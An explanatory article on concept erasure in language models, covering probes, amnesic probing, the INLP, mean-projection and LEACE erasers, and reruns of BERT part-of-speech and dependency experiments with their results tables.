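# Concept erasure as a test of what language models rely on

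## How an erasure experiment works

Concept erasure edits the internal state of a neural network so that a simple classifier can no longer read one chosen piece of information from it, such as a word's part of speech or the gender of the person a text describes. Much of the early work aimed to make models fairer. A model that screens job applicants cannot sort them by gender if no trace of gender reaches the step where it decides. From 2020 on, researchers also used the technique to study how language models work. They erase a concept, run the rest of the model, and measure its performance on a task. If performance drops, that is some evidence that the model had relied on the concept.

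A language model assigns probabilities to words given the text around them. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A series of layers revises these vectors, each mixing in information from other tokens. The output layer then converts the vector at a given position into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Many early erasure experiments used BERT, a 2018 model from Google researchers that fills in blanked-out words. The standard version has 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers, none of which is labeled as standing for "noun" or "plural".

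In this literature, a concept is a labelled property of a text or token with two or more values, such as singular and plural, noun and verb, or true and false. The labels come from outside the model, usually from human annotators or a tagging program.

### Probes and what they leave open

The older tool for finding a concept in hidden states is the probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept's value from a hidden state. The experimenter runs labelled sentences through the model, stores each token's hidden state h at some layer, and trains the probe on these pairs of hidden states and labels. A linear probe computes a score for each value as Wh + b, where W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a list of learned constants, and picks the value with the highest score. If the probe is clearly more accurate on new tokens than always guessing the most common label, the hidden states carry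 information about the concept in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A probe's score doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this limitation to the design of the experiment. The experimenter trains and freezes the model before training the probe on its hidden states, and the probe's score doesn't take the model's predictions into account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, points out that a hidden state can also hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

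Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can find a concept that doesn't help with the model's task. The task was natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They trained sentence encoders (simple word-averaging and recurrent networks, an older design than BERT's) only on sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe still read tense from one of these encoders with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for the same kind of encoder trained on an equal number of pairs of mixed tense. Most of the tense information probably came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with, because accuracy for that type of encoder fell to about 61% when the starting vectors were random.

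### The experiment, step by step

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed testing whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it. If a model needs part of speech to predict words, it should predict them worse once part of speech is removed. The paper's procedure, which later experiments vary in details, is as follows.

1. Collect hidden states at one layer for labelled text, and check with a probe that the concept is there. If the probe does no better than guessing, there is nothing to erase.
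2. Fit an eraser on these labelled hidden states. An eraser is a function r that takes a hidden state and returns an edited one from which a given class of probes, nearly always the linear ones, can no longer read the concept. Train a new probe on the edited states to confirm it.
3. Run the model on fresh text, replace h by r(h) at the chosen layer, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. The model's own weights stay as they were.
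4. Compare the model's behaviour with that of the unedited model.

Elazar and colleagues compared the model's predictions before and after the edit using two measures. One is accuracy, the share of words that the model predicts correctly. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is a word's probability before the edit and q its probability after. The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so it can detect changes in the probabilities even when the most probable word stays the same.

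The choice of layer limits what the result can show. An edit to the last hidden state, just before the output layer, tests only whether the output layer depends on the concept. Earlier layers may already have used it. Elazar and colleagues tentatively offer this explanation for why erasing phrase boundaries from the last hidden state did not hurt BERT's performance.

Any edit to a model's hidden states removes some information, and the loss may lower accuracy whatever that information was. A drop in accuracy after erasure is therefore not enough to show that the model uses the concept. Erasure removes one or more directions from the hidden states, which means changing the states so that they no longer differ along those lines through the space. A random-direction control removes the same number of directions but picks them at random. If the random edit lowers accuracy at least as much as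 the eraser does, the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses the concept.

The control has two weaknesses. When an eraser removes hundreds of BERT's 768 directions, removing as many random ones can ruin the model by itself, leaving little difference to measure. With a gentler eraser, the control can be too weak, because it matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, measured how far each edit moved BERT's hidden states, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. Similarity to the original states was 0.81 after an eraser removed 41 directions tied to grammatical function, and 0.97 after the removal of 41 random directions. Hidden states tend to vary a great deal along concept directions,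 but not along most random ones. So when the eraser does more damage than the control, the larger edit may account for part of the difference.

The gold-label control approaches the problem from the other side, by giving the concept back. Elazar and colleagues attached to each edited hidden state a short vector of 32 numbers standing for the token's true label, and retrained the output layer while the rest of the network stayed frozen. If accuracy returns, the missing label is enough to account for the damage. If it stays low, the eraser took more than the concept. Suppose, for example, that the eraser has also removed a word's position in the sentence, which correlates with its grammatical function. The true function label will not bring the position back. (Elazar and colleagues call this control "selectivity", a word that later work uses for how little an edit changes other concepts.)

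A full recovery of accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Elazar and colleagues concede that a retrained output layer may also use the labels to make up for unrelated losses. They also found that adding labels and retraining raises the *unedited* model's accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so recovery should be measured against that higher accuracy rather than the original. When BERT fills in a blanked-out word, the true label gives it more information than its hidden state originally held, since a probe on the hidden state at the blank gets the part of speech right only 84% of the time.

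### Three erasers

The three common erasers all build on the same operation, projecting a direction w out of a vector x. This replaces x with x − ((x·w)/(w·w)) w, which removes the part of x that lies along w and leaves the rest unchanged. The erasers differ in how they find the directions and in how much else they change.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, to remove gender from word vectors. INLP trains a linear probe with weights W₁ to predict the concept, then projects the hidden states onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors that W₁ maps to zero. That probe can no longer detect the concept, but a new one often can by using other directions, so INLP trains another probe on the projected states, projects again, and repeats until new probes fail. The eraser is the product of all the projections, r(x) = Pₘ…P₂P₁x,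 with Pᵢ = I − Wᵢ⁺Wᵢ, where I is the identity matrix and Wᵢ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Wᵢ, a generalization of the inverse to matrices that don't have one. Each round can remove as many directions as the concept has values. For a concept with 41 values, 20 rounds may call for removing 820 directions, more than the 768 dimensions of BERT's hidden states.

INLP needs so many rounds partly because the probe it usually trains is a support vector machine. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) observe in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that the boundary of such a probe depends mostly on the points at the edge of each class, not on the many points inside. One projection can therefore leave most of the points in the two classes well separated.

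*LEACE*, by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess (the same answer for every token, whatever its hidden state) if and only if all classes have the same mean hidden state. An eraser should therefore aim to make the class means equal. This removes everything that linear probes can learn from, without rounds of training.

Mean projection does this most directly. For two classes with mean hidden states μ₁ and μ₂, it projects out the difference w = μ₁ − μ₂, giving r(x) = x − ((x·w)/(w·w)) w. For more than two classes, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues use one direction per class, the mean of that class minus the mean of all other tokens, and project them all out together. Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed only one mean projection to remove gender from word vectors, while INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds.

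Haghighatkhah and colleagues also warn that a few outliers can pull a class mean away from most of the class, which makes the projection work poorly. This is compatible with the theorem because the two measure a probe's performance differently. The theorem is about the loss used to train the probe (cross-entropy, or any other convex loss), while Haghighatkhah and colleagues count misclassified points. Suppose one class has values −1, −1, −1 and 3 along some line, and another has 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both means are 0, so by the theorem a probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. But a threshold at zero classifies six of the eight points correctly.

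LEACE, the eraser that Belrose and colleagues derive from their theorem, equalises the class means with the smallest possible mean squared change to the hidden states, among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

The subtracted term, read from right to left, starts by subtracting the average hidden state E[X] from x. Multiplying by W (here a whitening matrix, not a probe's weights) then rescales the space so that the hidden states vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates correlate. P keeps only the part in the space spanned by the whitened covariance between hidden states and labels, which is the part that varies with the concept. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

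LEACE differs from mean projection because it uses whitening, and Belrose and colleagues give a small example where this helps. Let the first coordinate and the label each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal chance, and let the second coordinate be their sum. Only the second coordinate carries information about the label. Both methods erase that information completely. Mean projection sets the second coordinate to zero, a mean squared change of 2. LEACE sets it equal to the first coordinate, a mean squared change of 1. This keeps the part of the second coordinate that is unrelated to the label, which the first coordinate already predicts.

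### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that each hidden state has only two coordinates, which are uncorrelated, and that nouns and verbs are equally common. Nouns average (3, 1) and verbs average (−1, 1). The difference of the means is (4, 0), so the concept lies wholly along the first coordinate. The average over all tokens is (1, 1). Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, whitening only rescales each axis, and LEACE sets the first coordinate to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. A noun at (3.4, 2) moves to (1, 2), and a verb at (−0.8, 0.5) moves to (1, 0.5). Both classes now average (1, 1), so there is no difference in means for a linear probe to use.

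Now consider two models that share these hidden states and differ in the rule by which the output layer answers yes or no.

| Output rule | Noun (3.4, 2) | Verb (−0.8, 0.5) | Noun after erasure (1, 2) | Verb after erasure (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes if the first coordinate is above 0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Yes if the second coordinate is above 1 | yes | no | yes | no |

Before the edit, the two rules give identical answers on these two tokens, and a probe for part of speech does equally well on both models because their hidden states are the same. Erasure distinguishes the rules because it changes the answer for the verb under the first rule but changes no token's answer under the second.

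Under the first rule, erasure changes the answers only for verbs, though the rule uses the distinction just as much for nouns. This happens because the eraser leaves the first coordinate at 1. Mean projection, which does not add the average back, would set it to 0, so every token would get the answer no and only the answers for nouns would change. Therefore, if verbs lose more accuracy than nouns, it does not follow that the model relies on the concept more for verbs.

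### From changed behaviour to reliance

If the eraser removes the concept and the behaviour gets worse by more than a comparable random edit would explain, the experiment supports the inference that the model relied on the concept. This is evidence of necessity, meaning that the behaviour fails without that information. Activation patching, which copies part of a hidden state from one run of the model into another, mainly gives evidence of sufficiency. Elazar and colleagues also infer that if removal has little effect, the concept was not an important part of how the model did the task. These inferences can fail in four ways, two that hide real reliance and two that suggest reliance where there is none.

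Erasure may not remove a concept completely. After 35 rounds of INLP on gendered word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues found that a linear probe's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. The layers of a language model are also non-linear, so they may be able to use what a linear eraser leaves behind. There are signs of this in BERT. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of its first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 13 points of their usual accuracy. If a model's behaviour doesn't change after erasure, the reason may therefore be that some of the concept remained.

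The model may also store the information in more than one place. The eraser works on the whole vector, so it also removes a second linear copy in the same hidden state. But an eraser fitted to each token's own label may not remove information about that token from a neighbouring token's hidden state. For instance, the hidden state of "the" may well indicate that a noun is coming. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that unchanged performance does not show that the information went unused. For both reasons, a null result is weaker evidence than a change in performance.

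The eraser may also remove other information along with the concept. It identifies the concept only by its labels, so it removes whatever correlates with those labels in the data. If the model relied on some of that other information, its behaviour changes even if it did not rely on the concept. The gold-label control catches some of these cases, but not those where the retrained output layer can use the label in place of the lost information.

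Finally, the edited hidden state may be off-distribution, meaning unlike any that natural text produces. In the example above, erasure puts every token at 1 on the first coordinate, halfway between the average noun and the average verb, where a real model might have hardly any tokens. The later layers would then receive input unlike any they were trained on, and they may simply malfunction. The random-direction control may not reproduce this malfunction, because its edits are mostly smaller.

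## Part of speech and syntax in BERT

Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing with a study of which grammatical information BERT uses to predict words. They published the final version in 2021, and other researchers have since rerun parts of it with erasers that change the hidden states less. In all the reruns, BERT predicts words less well without part of speech or grammatical function, but the size of the drop differs between them, in one case by a factor of twelve.

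### Six properties in two settings

The study used the 12-layer version of BERT and erased six properties, one at a time:

- coarse part of speech, with 12 values such as noun, verb and determiner (words like "the" and "a")
- fine part of speech, with 45 values that also separate, for example, singular from plural nouns
- dependency label, a word's grammatical function in relation to another word, such as subject or object, with 41 values
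- named-entity label, which marks words that belong to a name and the kind of thing named, such as a person or an organization, with 19 values
- phrase start, which marks whether a phrase begins at the word
- phrase end, which marks whether a phrase ends there

For each property, Elazar and colleagues took 100,000 random tokens from annotated English text and ran INLP on BERT's last hidden states. They stopped when a new linear probe's accuracy was within one point of that from always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited hidden states to the output layer and counted how many words it predicted correctly.

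They did this in two settings. In the unmasked setting, BERT receives the whole sentence and has to reproduce each word. This is close to copying, and the unedited model gets 94.1% of words right. Erasing part of speech here tests whether the output layer uses the erased directions to tell one visible word from another. In the masked setting, a blank replaces one word at a time and BERT has to infer the word from its context, which the unedited model does with 57.0% accuracy. This setting is closer to the task BERT was built for and to what most people would mean by asking whether BERT uses grammar to predict words. Elazar and colleagues began with the unmasked setting because most probing studies had used hidden states of visible words.

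The table shows the percentage of words that BERT still predicted correctly after erasure, next to the random-direction control.

| Property | Directions removed, unmasked | After erasure | Random control | Directions removed, masked | After erasure | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 675 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
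| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named-entity label | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 95 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

(The named-entity and phrase labels come from a different text collection, on which the unedited model scores 94.0% unmasked and 57.7% masked.)

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points in the unmasked setting and 24 in the masked one, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 4 and 2. When Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back and retrained the output layer, unmasked accuracy rose to 97.3%, about what the unedited model reaches with the same labels and retraining. Erasing named-entity information had a similar but smaller effect, lowering unmasked accuracy by 11 points,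 compared with 1 for the control.

Erasing phrase boundaries barely changed unmasked accuracy, which rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The predicted probabilities also hardly changed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.01. In the masked setting, accuracy fell by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends, slightly more than under the control. The output layer therefore makes little or no use of phrase boundaries, though a linear probe can predict them with 83% to 86% accuracy.

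### Probe accuracy and the size of the effect

Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy on a property does not show how much the model relies on that property. Across the six properties in the unmasked setting, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was close to zero (absolute value 0.09, p = 0.87). Erasing dependency labels did the most damage, although the dependency probe was the least accurate of the six, at 76.0%. The phrase-start probe reached 85.1%, but erasing phrase starts did no damage.

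The correlation is weak evidence, because with only six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a probe has found. The named-entity probe had the highest accuracy, 93.5%, but always guessing the most common label would have been right 86.1% of the time. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats that guess raises the correlation with the damage to 0.77. The phrase boundaries are enough to show that a concept can be easy to read and have little effect when erased, but the experiment doesn't show that probe results and erasure results are unrelated in general.

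In both settings, ranking the six properties by accuracy lost gives exactly the same order as ranking them by number of directions removed. That number depends on how many values the property has and how many rounds INLP needs. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance because the eraser removed such different portions of the hidden state for each one.

### Why the dependency result is hard to read

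The apparently strongest result in the study, a drop in accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1% for dependency labels, is hard to interpret because INLP removed 738 of the 768 directions. Almost any edit that large would ruin the model, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12.3%.

In the masked setting, INLP identified 820 directions to remove, more than the hidden state has, so both the eraser and the control deleted everything. The output layer then gives the same answer for every blank and is right for 4.7% of words. If that is also the lowest possible accuracy in the unmasked setting, BERT could lose roughly 89 points there, and the random control alone removed 82 of them. Erasing dependency information lowered accuracy by 5 points more than the control did. The experiment would give much the same result whether the real effect of dependency information was 5 points or 50.

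In the gold-label control, which restored the true dependency labels and retrained the output layer, unmasked accuracy recovered to only 73.8%, compared with 97% to 98% for the unedited model with labels. More than 20 points of the loss therefore came from something other than the missing labels. In the masked setting, where all accuracy had been lost, restoring the labels raised it to only 20.5%. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that INLP must have removed other features along with the dependency labels, and attribute this partly to the number of directions removed.

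The result for fine part of speech is less extreme. After INLP removed 585 directions, unmasked accuracy fell to 12.3%, 44 points below the random-direction control at 56.5%. Restoring the labels raised accuracy to 92.7%. By these figures, fine part of speech easily passes the control, but the result was not stable.

### Which words suffered

Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech in the masked setting and found that the loss in accuracy varied widely with the class of the missing word.

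| Class of the missing word | Unedited | Random control | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction ("and", "but") | 78.0 | 72.9 | 4.3 |
| Particle | 96.4 | 95.7 | 18.7 |
| Determiner | 82.3 | 83.5 | 16.6 |
| Pronoun | 70.3 | 61.9 | 33.2 |
| Adposition ("of", "in") | 73.8 | 72.2 | 37.9 |
| Verb | 46.7 | 44.9 | 35.0 |
| Noun | 42.9 | 38.9 | 34.3 |

BERT started with higher accuracy on determiners than on nouns, so its accuracy on determiners could fall further, but the difference is just as clear in relative terms. BERT lost about 80% of its correct predictions for determiners and 95% for conjunctions, compared with 20% for nouns.

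Elazar and colleagues' explanation is that function words form small, closed sets, so part of speech provides most of the information needed to predict them. Only a handful of words are determiners, for example, but there are thousands of nouns, and a model has to use meaning to choose among them.

The errors fit this account. In the examples inspected, "and" became "rotate", "of" became "say" and "a" became "final". Elazar and colleagues then ran an automatic tagger over BERT's predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The number of predictions that were nouns or verbs rose from 200 before erasure to 3,982 (31%) afterwards.

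But the pattern could also come from where the edit places the tokens, as in the worked example with nouns and verbs. INLP, like mean projection, sets the tokens' components along the erased directions to zero without adding the average back. If zero is closer to the content words than to the function words, predictions will shift toward nouns and verbs even if BERT uses part of speech equally for all classes.

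A second experiment erased only the distinction between one class and all the others. Overall masked accuracy fell by 5.9 points when that class was determiners, 3.9 for punctuation and 3.6 for adpositions, but only 1.4 for verbs and 1.2 for nouns. Random edits lowered it by 0.5 to 0.9 points, barely less than the drop for nouns. The unevenness is therefore less likely to come from erasing all twelve classes together, but the problem of the zero point remains.

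### Erasing part of speech from earlier layers

An edit to the last layer tests only the output layer, so Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from one layer at a time and ran the later layers on the edited representations. They left out dependency labels and fine-grained part of speech because erasing them would have removed too many directions. For each layer, they compared the final word-prediction accuracy with the accuracy after a random edit.

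In the unmasked setting, erasing coarse part of speech or named-entity labels did the most harm at layer 11, with losses of 41 and 31 points respectively. In the masked setting, the losses peaked around layer 3 and again at layer 12 for coarse part of speech, and at layer 4 for named entities. Erasing phrase boundaries had the largest effects in the middle layers, 5 to 7, although the losses were small. This is some evidence that BERT no longer uses phrase boundaries by the last layer.

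The unmasked result for part of speech conflicts with an influential reading of probing work by Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), which holds that BERT handles part of speech in its early layers and more complex properties later. Probes can predict part of speech well from the early layers, but erasing it there doesn't hurt performance much. One reason may be that later layers rebuild some of what a linear eraser removes, and few layers remain to do this after an edit at layer 11.

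In 2023, Belrose and colleagues reran the unmasked experiment with LEACE, using 18 coarse part-of-speech tags. LEACE made part of speech unreadable to linear probes by reducing the rank of the hidden states (the number of independent directions in which they vary) by 17. For comparison, they ran 20 rounds of INLP, which reduced the rank by 360, but a probe could still predict part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common tag.

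Erasing part of speech from BERT reduced accuracy most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. LEACE edits up to layer 8 had only a mild effect. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, and that INLP removes too many dimensions for the drop at layer 6 to be strong evidence of where BERT uses part of speech.

This is a reasonable conclusion, but the change of eraser may not be the full explanation, since Elazar and colleagues had found a peak at layer 11 with INLP. The two INLP experiments use different tags and different numbers of rounds. Elazar and colleagues also plot the gap between erasure and a random edit with the same number of directions, while the rerun plots accuracy itself. Belrose and colleagues matched their random control to LEACE, which removes 18 directions, so it doesn't show how much of INLP's damage at layer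 6 would have come from removing any 360 directions. Layer 11 is still the best-supported answer for visible words, because two quite different edits produce a peak there. The evidence for a peak around layer 3 for masked words comes only from INLP.

### Reruns with mean projection and LEACE

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues returned to the last-layer experiment in 2025 and compared INLP, mean projection and LEACE on the same data, with both controls. They covered only dependency labels and the two versions of part of speech because the data for the other three properties was no longer available.

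Their INLP results differed from the original ones. The number of rounds INLP needs depends partly on random choices in training. This time INLP took more rounds for fine part of speech and removed 765 directions, compared with 585 for Elazar and colleagues. For dependency labels it removed 779.

At these numbers, INLP failed the random-direction control for dependency labels and fine part of speech, because the random edit lowered unmasked accuracy more than erasing the property did. Accuracy was 8.7% after erasing dependency labels and 4.7% after the random edit. For fine part of speech, it was 14.6% after erasure and 4.9% after the random edit. INLP passed only for coarse part of speech, where accuracy was 73.0% after erasure and 90.2% after the random edit. The original study's positive result for fine part of speech therefore did not replicate with the original eraser.

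This failure is partly due to the control. The 779 directions that INLP removed overlapped a great deal, because successive rounds of training found some of the same directions. Removing them reduced the rank by 629, from 739 to about 110. Random directions overlap much less, and 779 of them are more than enough to remove all 768 dimensions. The control therefore removed more than INLP did, so it is not surprising that it did more damage. The result is not evidence for or against BERT using dependency labels.

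Mean projection and LEACE avoid the problem because they remove only one direction per value, or at most 45 directions. Random edits of that size lowered BERT's accuracy by less than half a point. The next table shows how many points of accuracy BERT lost with each eraser, from baselines of 94.1% unmasked and 57.0% masked.

| Eraser | Dependency, unmasked | Fine part of speech, unmasked | Coarse part of speech, unmasked | Dependency, masked | Fine part of speech, masked | Coarse part of speech, masked |
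|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (Elazar and colleagues) | 87.1 | 81.8 | 32.2 | 52.3 | 51.0 | 23.7 |
| INLP (Dobrzeniecka and colleagues) | 85.4 | 79.5 | 21.2 | 40.0 | 43.0 | 23.7 |
| Mean projection | 14.6 | 28.7 | 7.3 | 12.4 | 22.8 | 8.4 |
| LEACE | 7.3 | 23.2 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 19.4 | 6.5 |

In all six comparisons, mean projection and LEACE did far more damage than removing random directions did. They removed the concepts about as well as INLP did. After either edit, an unmasked probe for dependency labels was right 14.3% of the time, compared with 11.4% for always guessing the most common label.

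Both methods also did well on the gold-label control. With the labels restored, their unmasked accuracy was 96.6% to 96.8% for all three properties, close to the unedited model's accuracy with labels. INLP reached only 87.1% for dependency labels and 92.2% for fine part of speech, which confirms that it had removed other useful information.

However, retraining could account for nearly all of the rise to 97% in the gold-label result. To add the labels, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had to remove part of BERT's output layer, and before retraining the altered model got between 0.1% and 6% of unmasked words right. They don't report a run that retrains the output layer without the labels, which would isolate the labels' effect.

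They also repeated the analysis by word class. Determiners lost 68 points under both mean projection and LEACE, while conjunctions lost 80 under mean projection and 60 under LEACE. Nouns lost 5 points under mean projection and gained 1 under LEACE, and verbs were unaffected. This supports the original finding that function words lose the most, including with LEACE, which does add the average back. But particles, which lost 78 points in the original study, lost none here, and neither did adpositions. The scores for conjunctions move in steps of 20 points, so the sample was probably very small, and only the largest differences deserve much weight.

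### How much of the effect depends on the eraser

The estimated drop in unmasked accuracy from erasing dependency labels is about 87 points with the original INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Since the model and task are the same in all three cases, differences this large show that the size of the drop does not measure how much BERT relies on grammatical function.

Much of INLP's excess is probably damage to information it wasn't meant to remove. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found direct signs of this in their experiments on gender in word vectors. After 35 rounds of INLP, the similarities between word vectors matched human similarity ratings better, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of the rise came between rounds 8 and 14, when little gender information was left to remove, so the removal of gender is unlikely to explain most of it. INLP's later rounds affected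 the correlation about as much as random projections did. Replacing every round after the eighth with a random projection still raised it to 0.486 on average, and a single mean projection followed by 34 random ones gave 0.478.

The number of directions removed cannot explain the difference between mean projection and LEACE, because both remove the same number. LEACE does change the states less. For dependency labels in the masked setting, the cosine similarity between the original and edited states was 0.89 after LEACE and 0.81 after mean projection. Larger edits also came with larger losses across properties. Under LEACE, fine part of speech had the lowest similarity, at 0.86, and the largest loss, while coarse part of speech had the highest similarity, at 0.93, and the smallest loss.

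This leaves some doubt about even the gentler erasers, because the random control makes a smaller change than either of them. Haghighatkhah and colleagues drew their random directions mostly from those along which the word vectors vary a lot, which is a stricter test, but none of the BERT experiments used such a control. Removing directions of this kind probably wouldn't account for the whole loss of 19 to 23 points that LEACE causes for fine part of speech. It might or might not account for the loss for coarse part of speech in the unmasked setting, which is only 4 points.

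Every eraser lowered accuracy for all three properties in both settings, and the two gentle erasers lowered it by much more than the random control did. The size of the drop depended on the eraser, and so did part of the ranking of the properties. In the original study, removing dependency labels lowered accuracy the most, while with mean projection and LEACE, removing fine part of speech lowered it by far the most. Removing coarse part of speech had the smallest effect in every case.

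Even a stable ranking would be hard to interpret as a ranking of reliance. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) argues that the cost of removing a property depends on how much its labels reveal about the text, which one can calculate without looking at any model. The paper defines this share as

ρ = I[T; W] / H[W],

where H[W] is the information in the text W (its entropy) and I[T; W] is the part of it that the labels T also carry. If an edited hidden state contains no information about T, it can hold at most a share 1 − ρ of the information in the text. The original hidden state holds some share σ that is useful for predicting its word. When ρ is greater than 1 − σ, the edit must therefore destroy some of that useful information, at least (ρ + σ − 1) H[W] of it, and the model's prediction loss rises roughly in step with ρ.

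By this argument, erasing fine part of speech should hurt any good language model more than erasing coarse part of speech, because 45 tags carry more information about a word than 12 do. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the BERT experiments, because it assumes that no probe of any kind can recover the labels, while the erasers here only stop linear probes from recovering them. Its condition is also demanding, because σ compares the information one hidden state carries about one word with the information in the whole text. For a sentence of ordinary length σ is small, so ρ would have to be close to 1. Even without the theorem, a larger drop for one property than for another may reflect how informative the labels are, and need not mean that BERT has a special mechanism for using them.

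## Removing part of speech from every layer

Erasing a concept at one layer removes it from the hidden states passed to the next layer, but later layers may be able to recompute it from neighbouring words or from the identity of the word itself, most of which the eraser leaves in place. If they do, the experiment tests only whether the model relies on that one layer's copy of the information.

Elazar and colleagues measured this recovery in BERT by using INLP to erase coarse part of speech from one layer, then training a new probe on each later layer. When no input words were masked, erasure at any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while erasure in the second half of the network lowered it by 17 to 46 points.

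When BERT had to fill in a blank, the pattern reversed, with recovery weakest after erasure in the lower layers. After erasure at layer 2, probes on the later layers were right only 33% to 42% of the time, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag. INLP makes large edits, so general damage may explain part of the weak recovery.

Erasing part of speech harmed word prediction most at layer 11 for visible words, and around layer 3 and at layer 12 for blanks. These are roughly the layers where BERT recovered least after erasure. The harm may therefore peak where recovery stops rather than where BERT uses part of speech most.

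Recovery also happens with erasure methods other than INLP and outside language models. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) applied LEACE after a model's first block to erase a measure of how far an object extends in space. One attention sub-layer later, a linear probe predicted the measure almost as well as in the unedited model (R² of 0.909 against 0.912).

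An experiment on DINOv2, an image model, shows one way this can happen. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used LEACE at layer 9 to erase information about an image's background during training. At that layer, a newly trained linear probe scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a non-linear probe still scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

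LEACE makes the class means equal but leaves differences in how the coordinates vary together. Suppose one class has hidden states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so LEACE has nothing to remove. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, and a layer that can compute products can turn this difference into one between the class means.

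### Erasing in sequence

Belrose and colleagues proposed erasing the concept at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They argue that INLP can't do this because it destroys so much other information that the model would output gibberish after edits at several layers. LEACE changes the hidden states much less, so a model is more likely to keep working after dozens of edits in a row.

1. Run labelled text through the model's embedding step to get the hidden states that enter the first layer.
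2. Fit a LEACE eraser on these states and their labels, and store it.
3. Apply the eraser, then run the first layer on the edited states. This gives the states that enter the second layer.
4. Fit a new eraser on those states, apply it, run the second layer, and continue in this way to the last layer.
5. Run the model on fresh text with all the stored erasers in place, and measure its loss.

Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model and switching them on together may leave some of the concept behind, though it is simpler. LEACE multiplies the centred hidden states by a matrix P. Belrose and colleagues prove that linear probes fail on the edited states if and only if PΣ = 0, where Σ contains the covariances between the hidden state's coordinates and the labels. An eraser fitted on the unedited model meets this condition for that model's Σ. But once the earlier layers receive edited input,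 they produce different hidden states with a different covariance matrix Σ′, and PΣ′ need not be zero.

Suppose the unedited model separates nouns from verbs along the first coordinate at layer 5. After erasure at layers 1 to 4, it may rebuild the distinction from context and place part of it along the second coordinate. An eraser fitted on the unedited model would remove only the first coordinate. Fitting the layer-5 eraser on the states the model computes after the earlier erasures lets it remove both.

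Scrubbing guarantees only that linear probes can't detect the concept at each layer's input, so the model may still use it in two ways. Each layer may use non-linear traces of the concept before the next eraser acts. The last eraser also acts on the input to the last layer, so the output layer can still use any information about the concept that the last layer rebuilds.

### Results on LLaMA and Pythia

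Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from seven models that predict the next token from the preceding ones. Three were LLaMA models from Meta, with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters (learned weights). The other four were from EleutherAI's Pythia family and ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters.

For the LLaMA models they used text from a replication of LLaMA's training data, and for the Pythia models they used the validation part of the Pile, the collection Pythia was trained on. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens and measured the loss on another 4.2 million. Neither collection comes with part-of-speech labels, so they used the spaCy software library to assign them. The erasers therefore remove whatever predicts spaCy's tags, including the incorrect ones.

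The random control removed the same number of directions at every layer. Belrose and colleagues drew a new random set for each batch of text and averaged the losses.

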